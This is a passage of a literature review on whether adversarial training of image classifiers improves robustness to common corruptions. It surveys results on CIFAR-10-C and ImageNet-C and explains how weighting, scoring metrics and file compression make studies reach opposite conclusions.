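Adversarial training can improve accuracy on corrupted images when the perturbation budget is small, but reduce it at the usual, larger budget. In *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ attacks of different sizes. Ordinary training gave 74.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training raised this to 82.7% at a budget of 1/255, a single brightness step, but lowered it to 73.8% at the usual 8/255.

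This may explain some of the earlier disagreement. Kireev and colleagues point out that researchers who found no benefit had usually tested publicly available networks, without adjusting the budget. Laugros and colleagues did train their own networks, but only with attacks larger than the budget that worked best here.

### Corruption accuracy at each budget

Kireev and colleagues trained a separate network at each of several budgets and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the 15 test corruptions. Because choosing a budget on the test corruptions can overstate a method's accuracy, they repeated the selection with the benchmark's four extra corruption types and got the same budgets on CIFAR-10. The extra types come from the same four groups as the test types, though, so this is a fairly weak check.

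The table gives their CIFAR-10-C results for $\ell_2$ adversarial training. A budget of 0 means ordinary training.

| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Impulse noise | 51.5% | 58.7% | 75.1% | 79.7% | 75.0% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
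| Frost | 80.6% | 84.4% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Mean of all 15 | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Adversarial training beats ordinary training on 12 of the 15 corruption types at a budget of 0.1, on 8 at 0.5, and on 6 at 1. Performance on fog and contrast gets worse even at 0.01, so a small budget reduces the harm but doesn't remove it.

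A budget of 0.1 is much smaller than the corruptions, most of which have an average length between 1 and 13, but it can be enough for Gaussian noise. By the half-space formula, the heaviest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, with $\sigma$ of about 0.1, crosses a flat boundary at distance 0.1 only 16% of the time. Larger budgets can therefore add only limited protection against this noise, while clean accuracy keeps falling. This reasoning doesn't cover JPEG compression or blur, where the 0.1 budget also helped.

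At 0.1, the robustness score rose from 0.78 to 0.89, while clean accuracy fell slightly, from 95.1% to 93.6%. Higher clean accuracy therefore does not explain the gain.

The networks tuned for corruptions also withstood $\ell_2$ attacks substantially better than the ordinary network. Both kinds of robustness therefore improve together as the budget rises from 0 to about 0.1. Beyond that, larger budgets increase resistance to large attacks but reduce corruption accuracy, so a study that compares only budgets of 0.1 and 1 will find a trade-off and miss the synergy.

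The best budget also depends on the network and the dataset. Gilmer and colleagues saw a mean gain of 4.6 points at 8/255, a budget at which ResNet-18 lost almost a point. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger network and other training settings. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the best $\ell_2$ budget raised corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%. The gain may be small partly because Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is up to four times as strong per pixel as in CIFAR-10-C, so by the half-space formula the errors would have to be up to four times as far away.

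### Gaussian augmentation has its own settings

Comparisons between adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation depend just as much on how researchers run the augmentation. Kireev and colleagues added noise of $\sigma = 0.05$ to every CIFAR-10 training image and found that the network's loss was lowest on test images with almost exactly that much noise, and higher on images with either more noise or less. They call this $\sigma$-overfitting.

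The noise nearly always has about the same length, 2.77 here, so training on it covers only a thin shell around each image and doesn't guarantee robustness to smaller perturbations inside it. Adversarial training also covers the inside, because the attack may use any perturbation up to the budget.

Leaving half of each training batch clean largely solved the problem on CIFAR-10. Corruption accuracy rose from 80.5% with noise on every image to 85.0% with noise on half of them, each at its best $\sigma$. On the ImageNet classes it rose from 46.7%, slightly worse than ordinary training, to 55.2%. Gaussian augmentation can therefore finish below or above adversarial training depending on this one choice. (Noise is also among the test corruptions, which gives Gaussian augmentation an advantage.)

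Kireev and colleagues also perturbed the values inside the network together with the pixels, to approximate attacks that limit how different an image looks instead of the $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation. This raised CIFAR-10-C accuracy a little further, to 84.1%. Adding this method to AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered images, raised accuracy from 86.6% to 88.5%, so adversarial training evidently adds something that ordinary data augmentation lacks.

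### Training against a learned noise distribution

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues let the attacker choose a distribution of noise instead of a separate perturbation for each image. They call the method adversarial noise training. It solves

$$\min_\theta\,\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big],$$

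where $p_\phi$ is the noise distribution and $\phi$ stands for the weights of a small second network, the generator, that produces it. In the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, the maximum is inside the average over images, so every image gets its own worst perturbation. Here one distribution has to serve for all images, which makes the attacker much weaker.

The generator receives random Gaussian values and transforms each pixel separately, so it can't produce a pattern across the image. The method then rescales the noise to a fixed $\ell_2$ length. Training alternates between updating the generator to raise the classifier's loss and updating the classifier to lower it. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from earlier versions so that the classifier stays robust to them. The method periodically replaces the generator with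 a new one trained from scratch, because an old one can get stuck producing noise that the classifier already handles.

Rusak and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They compared the resulting model with the same pretrained network after Gaussian augmentation, and with a ResNet-50 that other researchers had adversarially trained.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise types | $\ell_2$ attack of 0.12 | $\ell_\infty$ attack of 0.001 |
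|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 42.3% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian augmentation, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 49.4% | 47.1% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial noise training | 51.1% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial training | 29.1% | 32.0% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Both forms of noise training raised corruption robustness and adversarial robustness. The gains on ImageNet-C remained when the noise corruptions were excluded, so they don't come only from similarity between the training noise and the test corruptions. However, the attacks were very weak, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.001, or about a quarter of one 8-bit brightness step.

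The improvement under attack was also smaller than the $\sqrt{d}$ law would suggest. With adversarial noise training, the median length of Gaussian noise needed to change the label rose from 39.0 to 136.7. If the distance to the nearest error had grown by the same factor, well over half of the images should have survived an $\ell_2$ attack of 0.12, but only 50.1% did. Training on noise seems to have moved the decision boundary much farther in typical directions than in the directions attackers use.

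Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C by ten points, which Rusak and colleagues take as evidence that adversarial robustness does not bring corruption robustness. But the adversarially trained network was also much less accurate on clean images, at 60.5% compared with 75.2% for the ordinary network. Its ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to clean accuracy was 0.48, compared with 0.52. Lower clean accuracy therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the ten-point loss, and a modest decline in robustness accounts for the rest.

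### Separate statistics for attacked images

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, suspected that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images because clean and attacked images produce different internal values. Batch normalization, which heavy noise disrupted in the experiments of Nandy and colleagues, rescales these values using their mean and spread over a batch of images. If a batch mixes clean and attacked images, the recorded statistics fit neither kind.

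AdvProp, the solution by Xie and colleagues, gives the network two sets of normalization layers, a main set for clean images and an auxiliary set for attacked ones. All other weights are shared. For each clean batch, AdvProp uses PGD to create an attacked batch, running the network with the auxiliary layers. It then passes the clean batch through the main layers and the attacked batch through the auxiliary ones, adds the two losses and updates the weights. After training, the network uses only the main layers.

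"Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition" tested AdvProp on EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks ranging from the small B0 to the large B7, with attacks limited to between one and four brightness steps per pixel. For B7, clean ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.2%, and mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 59.4% to 52.9%. Corruption error fell for all eight sizes. In general, small networks did best with weak attacks and large ones with stronger attacks, perhaps because a small network has too little capacity to learn from both clean and adversarial images.

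AdvProp's separate normalization layers explain only part of its gain. B7 reached a corruption error of 56.0% when trained on the same mixture of clean and attacked images with a single set of normalization layers, about halfway between ordinary training and AdvProp. Training on half clean and half weakly attacked images therefore helped a network of this size even without separate layers. For ResNets, the same mixture with shared layers lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it slightly.

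Xie and colleagues aimed to improve recognition rather than defend against attacks, and they report corruption robustness but not accuracy under attack. Their results therefore show that training on adversarial images can improve robustness to corruptions, but not that the finished network has both kinds of robustness. The main layers might be less resistant to attacks than the auxiliary layers, because training never sends attacked images through them.

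When Kireev and colleagues retested AdvProp on CIFAR-10, its mean corruption accuracy was 82.9%, almost the same as the 82.7% from plain $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training at its best budget. On fog, AdvProp scored 88.2%, compared with 77.5% for their best $\ell_2$ network and 88.5% for ordinary training. On Gaussian noise, it scored 77.0%, compared with 83.4% for the $\ell_2$ network. Separate normalization thus nearly eliminated the loss on fog but gave a smaller gain on noise.

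### Correlation among robust networks

Testing for a correlation between the two kinds of robustness, unlike testing for transfer, requires many trained networks. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues created a public collection of networks for such comparisons. They measured adversarial robustness with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. For CIFAR-10, the collection had 39 networks built to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 8/255 and 17 built to resist $\ell_2$ attacks of size 0.5.

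In one comparison, networks with higher accuracy under attack tended to have higher accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and on two sets of unaltered photographs: CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, and CINIC-10, which takes images from another source. On CIFAR-10-C, many robust networks were also more accurate than the ordinary network, especially those built to resist $\ell_2$ attacks.

This correlation supports synergy only weakly. Croce and colleagues note that networks with higher accuracy under attack often had higher clean accuracy too, which by itself would improve their scores on the other test sets. Some of the networks had trained on extra data, which helps both on clean images and under attack. The correlation also comes mostly from comparing robust networks with each other, so it provides little evidence about what happens when an ordinary network becomes robust.

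### Controlling for clean accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, developed a way to separate robustness from clean accuracy. They evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. For each altered test set, they used 78 ordinary networks to fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on that set from clean accuracy. The effective robustness of a network $f$ is how far it rises above the curve:

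$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is clean accuracy and $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the altered set. A network that does better on altered images only because it does better on all images has an effective robustness of zero.

A network can also have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice if its training method lowers both accuracies but lowers $\text{acc}_2$ by less than the curve predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in $\text{acc}_2$ when a method is applied to a network. A useful method should have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness.

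They mainly wanted to know whether robustness to computer-made changes predicts robustness to natural distribution shifts, which are differences between sets of real, unedited photographs. One such set is ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Among the ordinary networks, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly ($r^2 = 1.00$). Among the other networks, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to PGD attacks.

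The two figures show that adversarial robustness and corruption robustness both have little to do with performance on ImageNetV2, so a strong link between the two kinds of robustness on a benchmark would not guarantee a benefit on new photographs. Neither figure measures the correlation between them. In the experiments of Kireev and colleagues, the $\ell_2$ network that did best on corruptions scored the same as the ordinary network (33.2%) on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

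Adversarial training helped with some natural shifts. Taori and colleagues tested networks on groups of neighbouring video frames that look nearly the same to people, and scored each network on its worst frame in each group. On one of the two video sets, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Their relative robustness was −8.5 points for ResNet-50 models, so the ordinary networks still got more of the worst frames right. On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points.

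Controlling for clean accuracy also changes how AdvProp's results look. Without AdvProp, moving from EfficientNet-B5 to B7 raises clean accuracy by 0.8 points, lowers corruption error by 2.9 and raises accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult real photographs, by 8.3. Adding AdvProp to B7 raises clean accuracy by 0.7 points, lowers corruption error by 6.5 and raises ImageNet-A accuracy by 7.0. The gain on real photographs is about as large as expected from the higher clean accuracy, but the gain on corruptions is more than twice as large as expected. This is a rough estimate from a few networks, but it agrees with the separation Taori and colleagues found between synthetic and natural changes.

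### A trade-off within each architecture

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, compared 55 ImageNet networks in a benchmark called ARES-Bench. The models are convolutional networks and vision transformers, with training methods that include ordinary training, adversarial training, pretraining on larger datasets and self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels. The tests cover adversarial attacks, four sets of real images that differ from ImageNet, and three synthetic sets, including ImageNet-C.

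Liu and colleagues found that, for a given architecture, adversarial training improved resistance to attacks but reduced performance on most of the altered test sets. They argue that adversarial training teaches models features that are based more on shape and closer to those people use, but that these features generalize poorly to real-world changes. However, most of their natural robustness scores are plain accuracies, so any loss of clean accuracy also counts as a loss of natural robustness.

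Adversarial and natural-noise robustness can be positively correlated across a collection of networks even if adversarial training trades one for the other within each architecture, because a better architecture or more training data can improve both. In ARES-Bench, pretraining on larger datasets significantly improved natural robustness and gave adversarial training a better starting point. Adversarial training worked much better on transformers than on convolutional networks, and the best architecture, the Swin Transformer, kept over 60% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 4/255.

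The strength of the test attack also affects the result. Liu and colleagues describe two earlier studies that disagreed about whether transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks, and they attribute the disagreement to the different attack sizes the studies used. They therefore plot accuracy over a range of attack sizes instead of reporting it at one.

In PRBench, adversarial training improved robustness to random perturbations. This is consistent with the trade-off between adversarial and natural-noise robustness in ARES-Bench, because PRBench used small perturbations, while the ARES-Bench test sets contain much larger changes.

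### When the training data contain a misleading cue

Some natural shifts hurt a classifier because it relies on a cue that no longer works. If most water birds in the training photographs appear in front of water, a network may learn to recognize the background and then fail on a duck in a field. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang work out when adversarial perturbations strengthen or weaken reliance on such cues. In earlier theoretical work, Moayeri and colleagues found that $\ell_2$ adversarial training strengthens it, and that $\ell_\infty$ training does so if the misleading feature has a larger scale.

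The model has two classes, $y = \pm 1$, and two features. The core feature (the bird) always matches the class, while the spurious feature (the background) matches it in a fraction $\zeta$ of the training data. Each feature is Ga​ussian, centred at either $+\mu_n$ or $-\mu_n$, and a larger $\mu_n$ makes it easier to tell which. The classifier is linear. At test time the background matches the class only half the time, so it no longer helps predict the class.

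Full adversarial training is hard to analyse, so Wang, Pan and Wang use two stages. They find the best classifier for the clean data, attack every training example once against it, and then find the best classifier for the attacked data. If the second classifier does better than the first on the balanced test data, the perturbations have helped.

In a small example, both features have a variance of 1, with $\mu_1 = 1$ for the bird and $\mu_2 = 2$ for the background. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\epsilon$ moves both features by $\epsilon$ against the true class, so the bird's average agreement with the class drops from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_1 - \epsilon$, and the background's drops from $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$ to $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2 - \epsilon$.

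With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\zeta = 0.6$, the background loses a quarter of its average agreement and the bird loses a tenth. The ratio of the best classifier's weight on the background to its weight on the bird falls from 0.08 to 0.07. With the same $\epsilon$ and $\zeta = 0.95$, the background loses only 6% of its average agreement, and the ratio rises from 0.89 to 1.25. The same attack therefore helps slightly when the misleading background cue is weak but does considerable harm when it is strong.

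This agrees with the paper's general results. When the spurious feature is easier to read than the core feature and nearly always agrees with the class, training with either $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ perturbations makes the classifier less robust to the shift. Training with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can help if the spurious feature is only moderately correlated with the class, or if the core feature is easier to read. $\ell_2$ perturbations showed no consistent benefit. They change each feature in proportion to the weight the classifier gives it, so they have little effect on low-weight features and mostly disrupt the feature the classifier already relies on.

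Wang, Pan and Wang confirmed the pattern on two-dimensional artificial data, using both the two-stage method and standard adversarial training. They did not test photographs or neural networks, where it is hard to measure how easily a network can extract each feature. The shift they studied also differs from blur or fog because it changes how often two features occur together without degrading the images.

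## How test sets, averages and definitions produce opposite conclusions

Researchers disagree partly because they use different networks and training budgets, but also because they summarize similar results in different ways. When Laugros and colleagues trained a network on PGD attacks, its average robustness to natural noise did not change, but averaging the same scores with more weight on noise and blur gives a clear gain.

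### How often to count noise and blur

Laugros and colleagues object that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no obstructions, translations or rotations. Noise and blur are 7 of its 15 corruption types, or 47% of the average. Their own list of ten perturbations includes one kind of each, Gaussian noise and defocus blur, which together make up 20%. Adversarial training helps most with noise and blur, so its average benefit looks larger when a benchmark includes more of them.

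An illustrative calculation, which neither team made, shows how much. PGD training changed the robustness score by +0.14 on Gaussian noise, +0.16 on blur, −0.12 on contrast and −0.07 on brightness. If noise counts three times, blur four times and the other two once each, as in ImageNet-C, the average change is

$$\frac{3(0.14) + 4(0.16) - 0.12 - 0.07}{9} \approx 0.10.$$

The equally weighted average over all ten perturbations is 0.004.

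The calculation covers only nine of the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C, and it assumes every noise and every blur gains as much as the one of its kind that was tested. The six missing types would have to lose about 0.145 on average to cancel the gain. Fog might lose that much, but JPEG compression probably wouldn't, since it barely affected even the standard network.

The average change would be zero if noise and blur made up about 18% of the perturbations, because those two gain 0.15 on average and the other eight lose about 0.03. They make up 20% of this list of ten, which is why its average shows almost no effect.

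*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* reports a real case of this kind. Rusak and colleagues tested an AlexNet that other researchers had trained against universal perturbations, which are single patterns that each fool a network on many images. This training raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 21.1% to 22.2%, but it lowered accuracy from 23.9% to 23.1% when the three noise types were excluded.

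The right weights depend on the purpose. Counting each kind of robustness once, as Laugros and colleagues do, suits a researcher who wants to know how many separate weaknesses a training method repairs. Someone installing a camera should weight each corruption by how often the camera will meet it. In dim light, the images would contain a lot of noise, and PGD training would probably help. On a production line where parts arrive shifted, tilted or upside down, PGD training lowers the relevant scores by 0.03 on average. If any failure is dangerous, the lowest score matters more than the average. Both networks score lowest on colour shifts, where PGD training reduces the score from 0.72 to 0.69.

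Drenkow and colleagues criticize equal weights for a similar reason: natural conditions differ widely in frequency and consequences. They propose modelling how an image arises, from the scene through the sensor to the stored file, and stating how likely each condition is. Choosing the weights means choosing the corrupted distribution $q$ in the definition of corruption robustness, so two studies with different weights measure different quantities.

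Of the 53 studies on non-adversarial robustness in their review, 25 focused on sensor corruptions, such as noise and blur, while nine focused on environmental ones, such as lighting and rain. An average over these studies would therefore favour adversarial training. But noise may deserve extra weight, because 20 of the 31 studies that compared several categories found it the most damaging.

### Accuracy and robustness scores can rank networks differently

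Researchers also disagree on how to score a single corruption. Rusak and colleagues report the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one on images with zoom blur. On clean images, the two models' accuracies are 75.2% and 60.5%. The table shows four scores calculated from the clean and zoom-blur accuracies.

| Score on zoom blur | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Better network |
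|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 36.2% | 31.4% | Ordinary |
| Accuracy divided by the network's own clean accuracy | 0.48 | 0.52 | Adversarially trained |
| Points lost from the network's own clean accuracy | 39.0 | 29.1 | Adversarially trained |
| Points lost from the ordinary network's clean accuracy | 39.0 | 43.8 | Ordinary |

Laugros and colleagues use the second score, and Gulshad and colleagues use the fourth. If both teams had tested these networks, they could have reported opposite effects of adversarial training.

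The first two scores can rank the networks in opposite orders whenever adversarial training lowers accuracy on corrupted images by a smaller proportion than it lowers clean accuracy. Here clean accuracy falls by about a fifth. The ordinary network scores 36.2% on zoom blur, so an adversarially trained network scoring between 29.1% and 36.2% would be worse by accuracy but better by robustness score. On fog, accuracy drops from 45.8% to 5.8%, far below the corresponding range, and the adversarially trained network is worse on all four scores.

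Plain accuracy suits someone choosing a network to use, because a small drop in accuracy under corruption is no help if the network was poor to begin with. The robustness score suits a researcher who wants to know how much the corruption itself reduces accuracy. Most studies use plain accuracy. Of the image classification studies that Drenkow and colleagues reviewed, 28 reported accuracy, seven used mean corruption error and two used the robustness score.

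The next table shows the combined effect of scoring and weighting for the PGD-trained network of Laugros and colleagues, with the same assumed fall in clean accuracy, from 83% to about 75%.

| Weighting | Robustness score, standard to PGD-trained | Accuracy, standard to PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ten perturbations equally | 0.85 to 0.85 | 71% to 63% |
| Noise three times, blur four times, contrast and brightness once | 0.82 to 0.91 | 68% to 68% |

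The same experiment could therefore support independence, synergy or a trade-off. The accuracy column depends on an assumed clean accuracy, but any sizeable loss of clean accuracy would shift the results in the same direction.

### The same corruption in memory and in a file

Two teams can use the same corruptions, weights and score and still test different images. Ford and colleagues, in the preprint of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, tested ImageNet-C in two ways. They applied the corruptions in memory and classified the results directly, and they also classified the benchmark's released image files. Those files are JPEGs, so each corrupted image has also been compressed.

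An Inception v3 network trained on Gaussian noise scored 57% on images with the most severe Gaussian noise added in memory, but 10% on the released files, which were compressed. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. In the paper's example, the network was 99% confident that a noisy picture showed a space shuttle, but it labelled the compressed version "submarine".

Compression also changes how much noise training appears to help, as the following accuracies show.

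| Corruption | In memory, ordinary | In memory, noise-trained | Released files, ordinary | Released files, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, all severities | 40.3% | 67.5% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Contrast, severity 1 | 68.2% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 63.9% |
| Contrast, severity 3 | 53.9% | 47.6% | 42.0% | 42.4% |
| Contrast, severity 5 | 9.7% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Fog, severity 1 | 67.3% | 65.1% | 61.3% | 62.9% |
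| Fog, severity 3 | 59.5% | 53.8% | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| Fog, severity 5 | 51.0% | 39.6% | 42.9% | 40.3% |

On Gaussian noise, the benefit of noise training shrinks from 27 points to less than four. On fog and contrast at the three lower severities, noise training hurts accuracy in memory but helps slightly on the files, probably because the files contain JPEG compression as well as the fog or contrast change. Noise training raised accuracy on JPEG compression from 56.2% to 63.6% in memory, and that gain may offset the harm from mild fog.

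Some noise-trained networks still classify many of the compressed images correctly. Rusak and colleagues tested on the released files, as the benchmark's makers advise. Their ResNet-50, trained on noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, scored 58% on Gaussian noise, averaged over the severities. They started from a pretrained network and kept half of each batch clean, while Ford and colleagues trained from scratch with noise on every image. The drop to 10% therefore depends on the network and its training as well as on the files.

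CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem because its makers stored the images without further compression. Adversarial training raised mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 4.6 points in Ford and colleagues' experiments but lowered it on ImageNet-C by ten points in Rusak and colleagues' experiments. This is one of the most visible conflicts in the literature, and the two comparisons differ in file format as well as dataset, network and attack budget. Compression probably doesn't explain the drop on ImageNet-C, though. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 did better than the ordinary one on the JPEG corruption, 56.3% against 53.4%, so compressed files should have favoured it if anything.

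### Equal norm and equal visibility

To compare an attack with natural noise, researchers also have to decide when the two are equally large. One option is to give them the same norm, which measures how much damage comes from choosing the perturbation's direction to fool the classifier. The attack will nearly always cause more errors in this comparison, because Gaussian noise with the same norm as a typical attack is too faint to cause many.

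Another option is to make the changes equally visible. Norms are a poor guide to visibility. Flipping one pixel from black to white has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1, about 32 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, but few people would notice it. A comparison at equal visibility tests whether people can trust a network on pictures that look fine to them. The brightness change in such a comparison may have a norm many times larger than the attack's.

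Laugros and colleagues increased the natural perturbations until the images became visually disturbing, but they limited the attacks by $\ell_\infty$ norm. These limits are reasonable if each range reflects what a network will face in use, but they don't match the two kinds of perturbation by either norm or visibility.

Changes with equal norms can even differ in whether the picture still shows the same thing. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a rose hip. Gaussian noise, motion blur and stronger colour saturation can each change the photograph by 240/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and leave the rose hip recognizable. Another change of the same size turns it into a picture of a different class. An $\ell_\infty$ budget that allows the first three changes also allows the fourth, for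 which the original label would be wrong.

They propose a measure that depends on direction as well as size. For an image $x$, take training images $\tilde{x}$ from other classes, and let $u$ be the direction of length 1 from $x$ towards $\tilde{x}$. The threat of a perturbation $\delta$ is

$$d_{\text{PD}}(x,\delta) = \max_{\tilde{x}}\;\frac{\max(\delta\cdot u,\,0)}{\tfrac12\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2}.$$

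The measure reaches 1 when the perturbation moves the image halfway towards a picture of another class. The ImageNet calculation used 50 pictures from each of the other classes, which gave about 50,000 directions.

By this measure, Gaussian noise is a small change, for the same reason that the $\sqrt{d}$ law holds. The heaviest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has $\sigma = 0.38$ and a length of about 147, but it typically moves the image only about 0.38 along any given direction. Even across 50,000 directions, the largest movement is usually below 2. By comparison, two photographs whose pixel values typically differ by 0.3 are about 116 apart, so the halfway point between them is 58 from each.

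Loss of contrast behaves differently because it removes part of the image, which brings it closer to images of every other class. If two unrelated images have the same average brightness and contrast, removing 80% of the contrast from one gives a threat of 0.8. This effect does not cancel out, however many pixels the image has.

Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 kinds of corruption at five severities to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Many of the corruptions were as large in $\ell_\infty$ as the difference between two photographs of different classes. With the new measure, a single threshold could admit most corruptions and exclude those differences. Severe weather and digital corruptions still scored high, and weather was harder than Gaussian or shot noise at a similar severity level, so an average over severity levels mixes changes of unequal difficulty. The measure has arbitrary parts,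 such as the factor of one half and the choice of training images, but it shows how much a comparison depends on the way size is measured.

How perturbation size is measured also affects whether one kind of robustness implies the other. Most common corruptions have a threat below 1, so a classifier that withstood every perturbation below that limit would also withstand them. Robustness within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 doesn't guarantee this. Laugros and colleagues anticipated this point when they suggested that a wide enough definition of adversarial attacks might let engineers address both problems together.

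### Which of the four papers contradict each other

The four papers at the centre of the debate make different claims.

| Paper | Type of claim | Noise | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues (2016) | Gap and implication | Random and semi-random | Any classifier with a flat enough boundary |
| Laugros and colleagues (2019) | Transfer (none found) | Ten natural perturbations | Networks retrained on noise or on attacks |
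| Gilmer and colleagues (2019) | Implication and transfer | Gaussian for the implication, the standard corruptions for transfer | Any classifier for noisy images, a nearly flat boundary for clean ones |
| Li and colleagues (2018) | Implication | Gaussian or Laplace, added at test time | A vote over noisy copies |

None of them tests for correlation across a large collection of models.

The papers by Fawzi and colleagues and by Gilmer and colleagues are compatible because both rely on the geometry of a nearly flat decision boundary, although researchers often cite the first for independence and the second for synergy. The guarantee in Li and colleagues' paper applies only to the vote, so it doesn't contradict any of the other three papers.

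Laugros and colleagues' general conclusion that the two kinds of robustness are independent conflicts with the 2016 theorem only if it includes Gaussian noise. Given the theorem's fixed ratio, adversarial training should help with that noise, as it did in their experiments.

The only direct contradiction is on transfer, between Laugros and colleagues and Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, and their summaries disagree more than their data do. The abstract by Ford and colleagues says that improving adversarial robustness "should go hand in hand" with better performance on realistic corruptions, while Laugros and colleagues say they prove independence. Yet both teams found that adversarial training helps with noise and blur and hurts with loss of contrast, and Ford and colleagues limit their claim to "many types" of corruption in their conclusion.

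Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately improved robustness to attacks, while Laugros and colleagues found no improvement, even under black-box attacks, where one could have shown up. Their training included Gaussian noise as only one of ten perturbations, which may have diluted its effect. The weighting of corruptions cannot explain this disagreement, because accuracy under attack is not averaged over corruptions.

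### How surveys describe the disagreement

Surveys tend to cover the two fields separately and say little about the dispute. Drenkow and colleagues leave adversarial robustness out of their review, partly because experiments by Laugros and colleagues raised questions about how strong the connection is. They add that one can only speculate about whether a defence against attacks helps with natural corruptions until someone tests it on them. Wang and colleagues distinguish adversarial from natural perturbations by whether an attacker designed them.

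*A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) also treats adversarial and natural-noise robustness as two main branches. It describes a study by Ziyadinov and Tereshonok in which training on noisy data improved resilience to attacks. This is evidence of transfer between the branches, but the paper lists the study only under natural perturbations.

Rusak and colleagues give the fullest account of the conflict in their related-work section, which lists results on both sides, many of them for different perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues found that resistance to $\ell_\infty$ attacks doesn't help with rotations and translations, but they did not test noise. Kang and colleagues found that adversarial training helps with elastic distortion and JPEG compression on 100 ImageNet classes. Tramèr and Boneh proved for a simple classification task that robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks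 does not transfer to $\ell_1$ attacks, so adversarial robustness is more than one property.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a method meant to defend against attacks, improved accuracy on a corrupted version of a small ImageNet dataset. Ford and colleagues cite this alongside their own results as a benefit of adversarial training. But Engstrom and colleagues later found that adversarial logit pairing does not increase adversarial robustness, so greater resistance to attacks can't explain the improvement on corrupted images.
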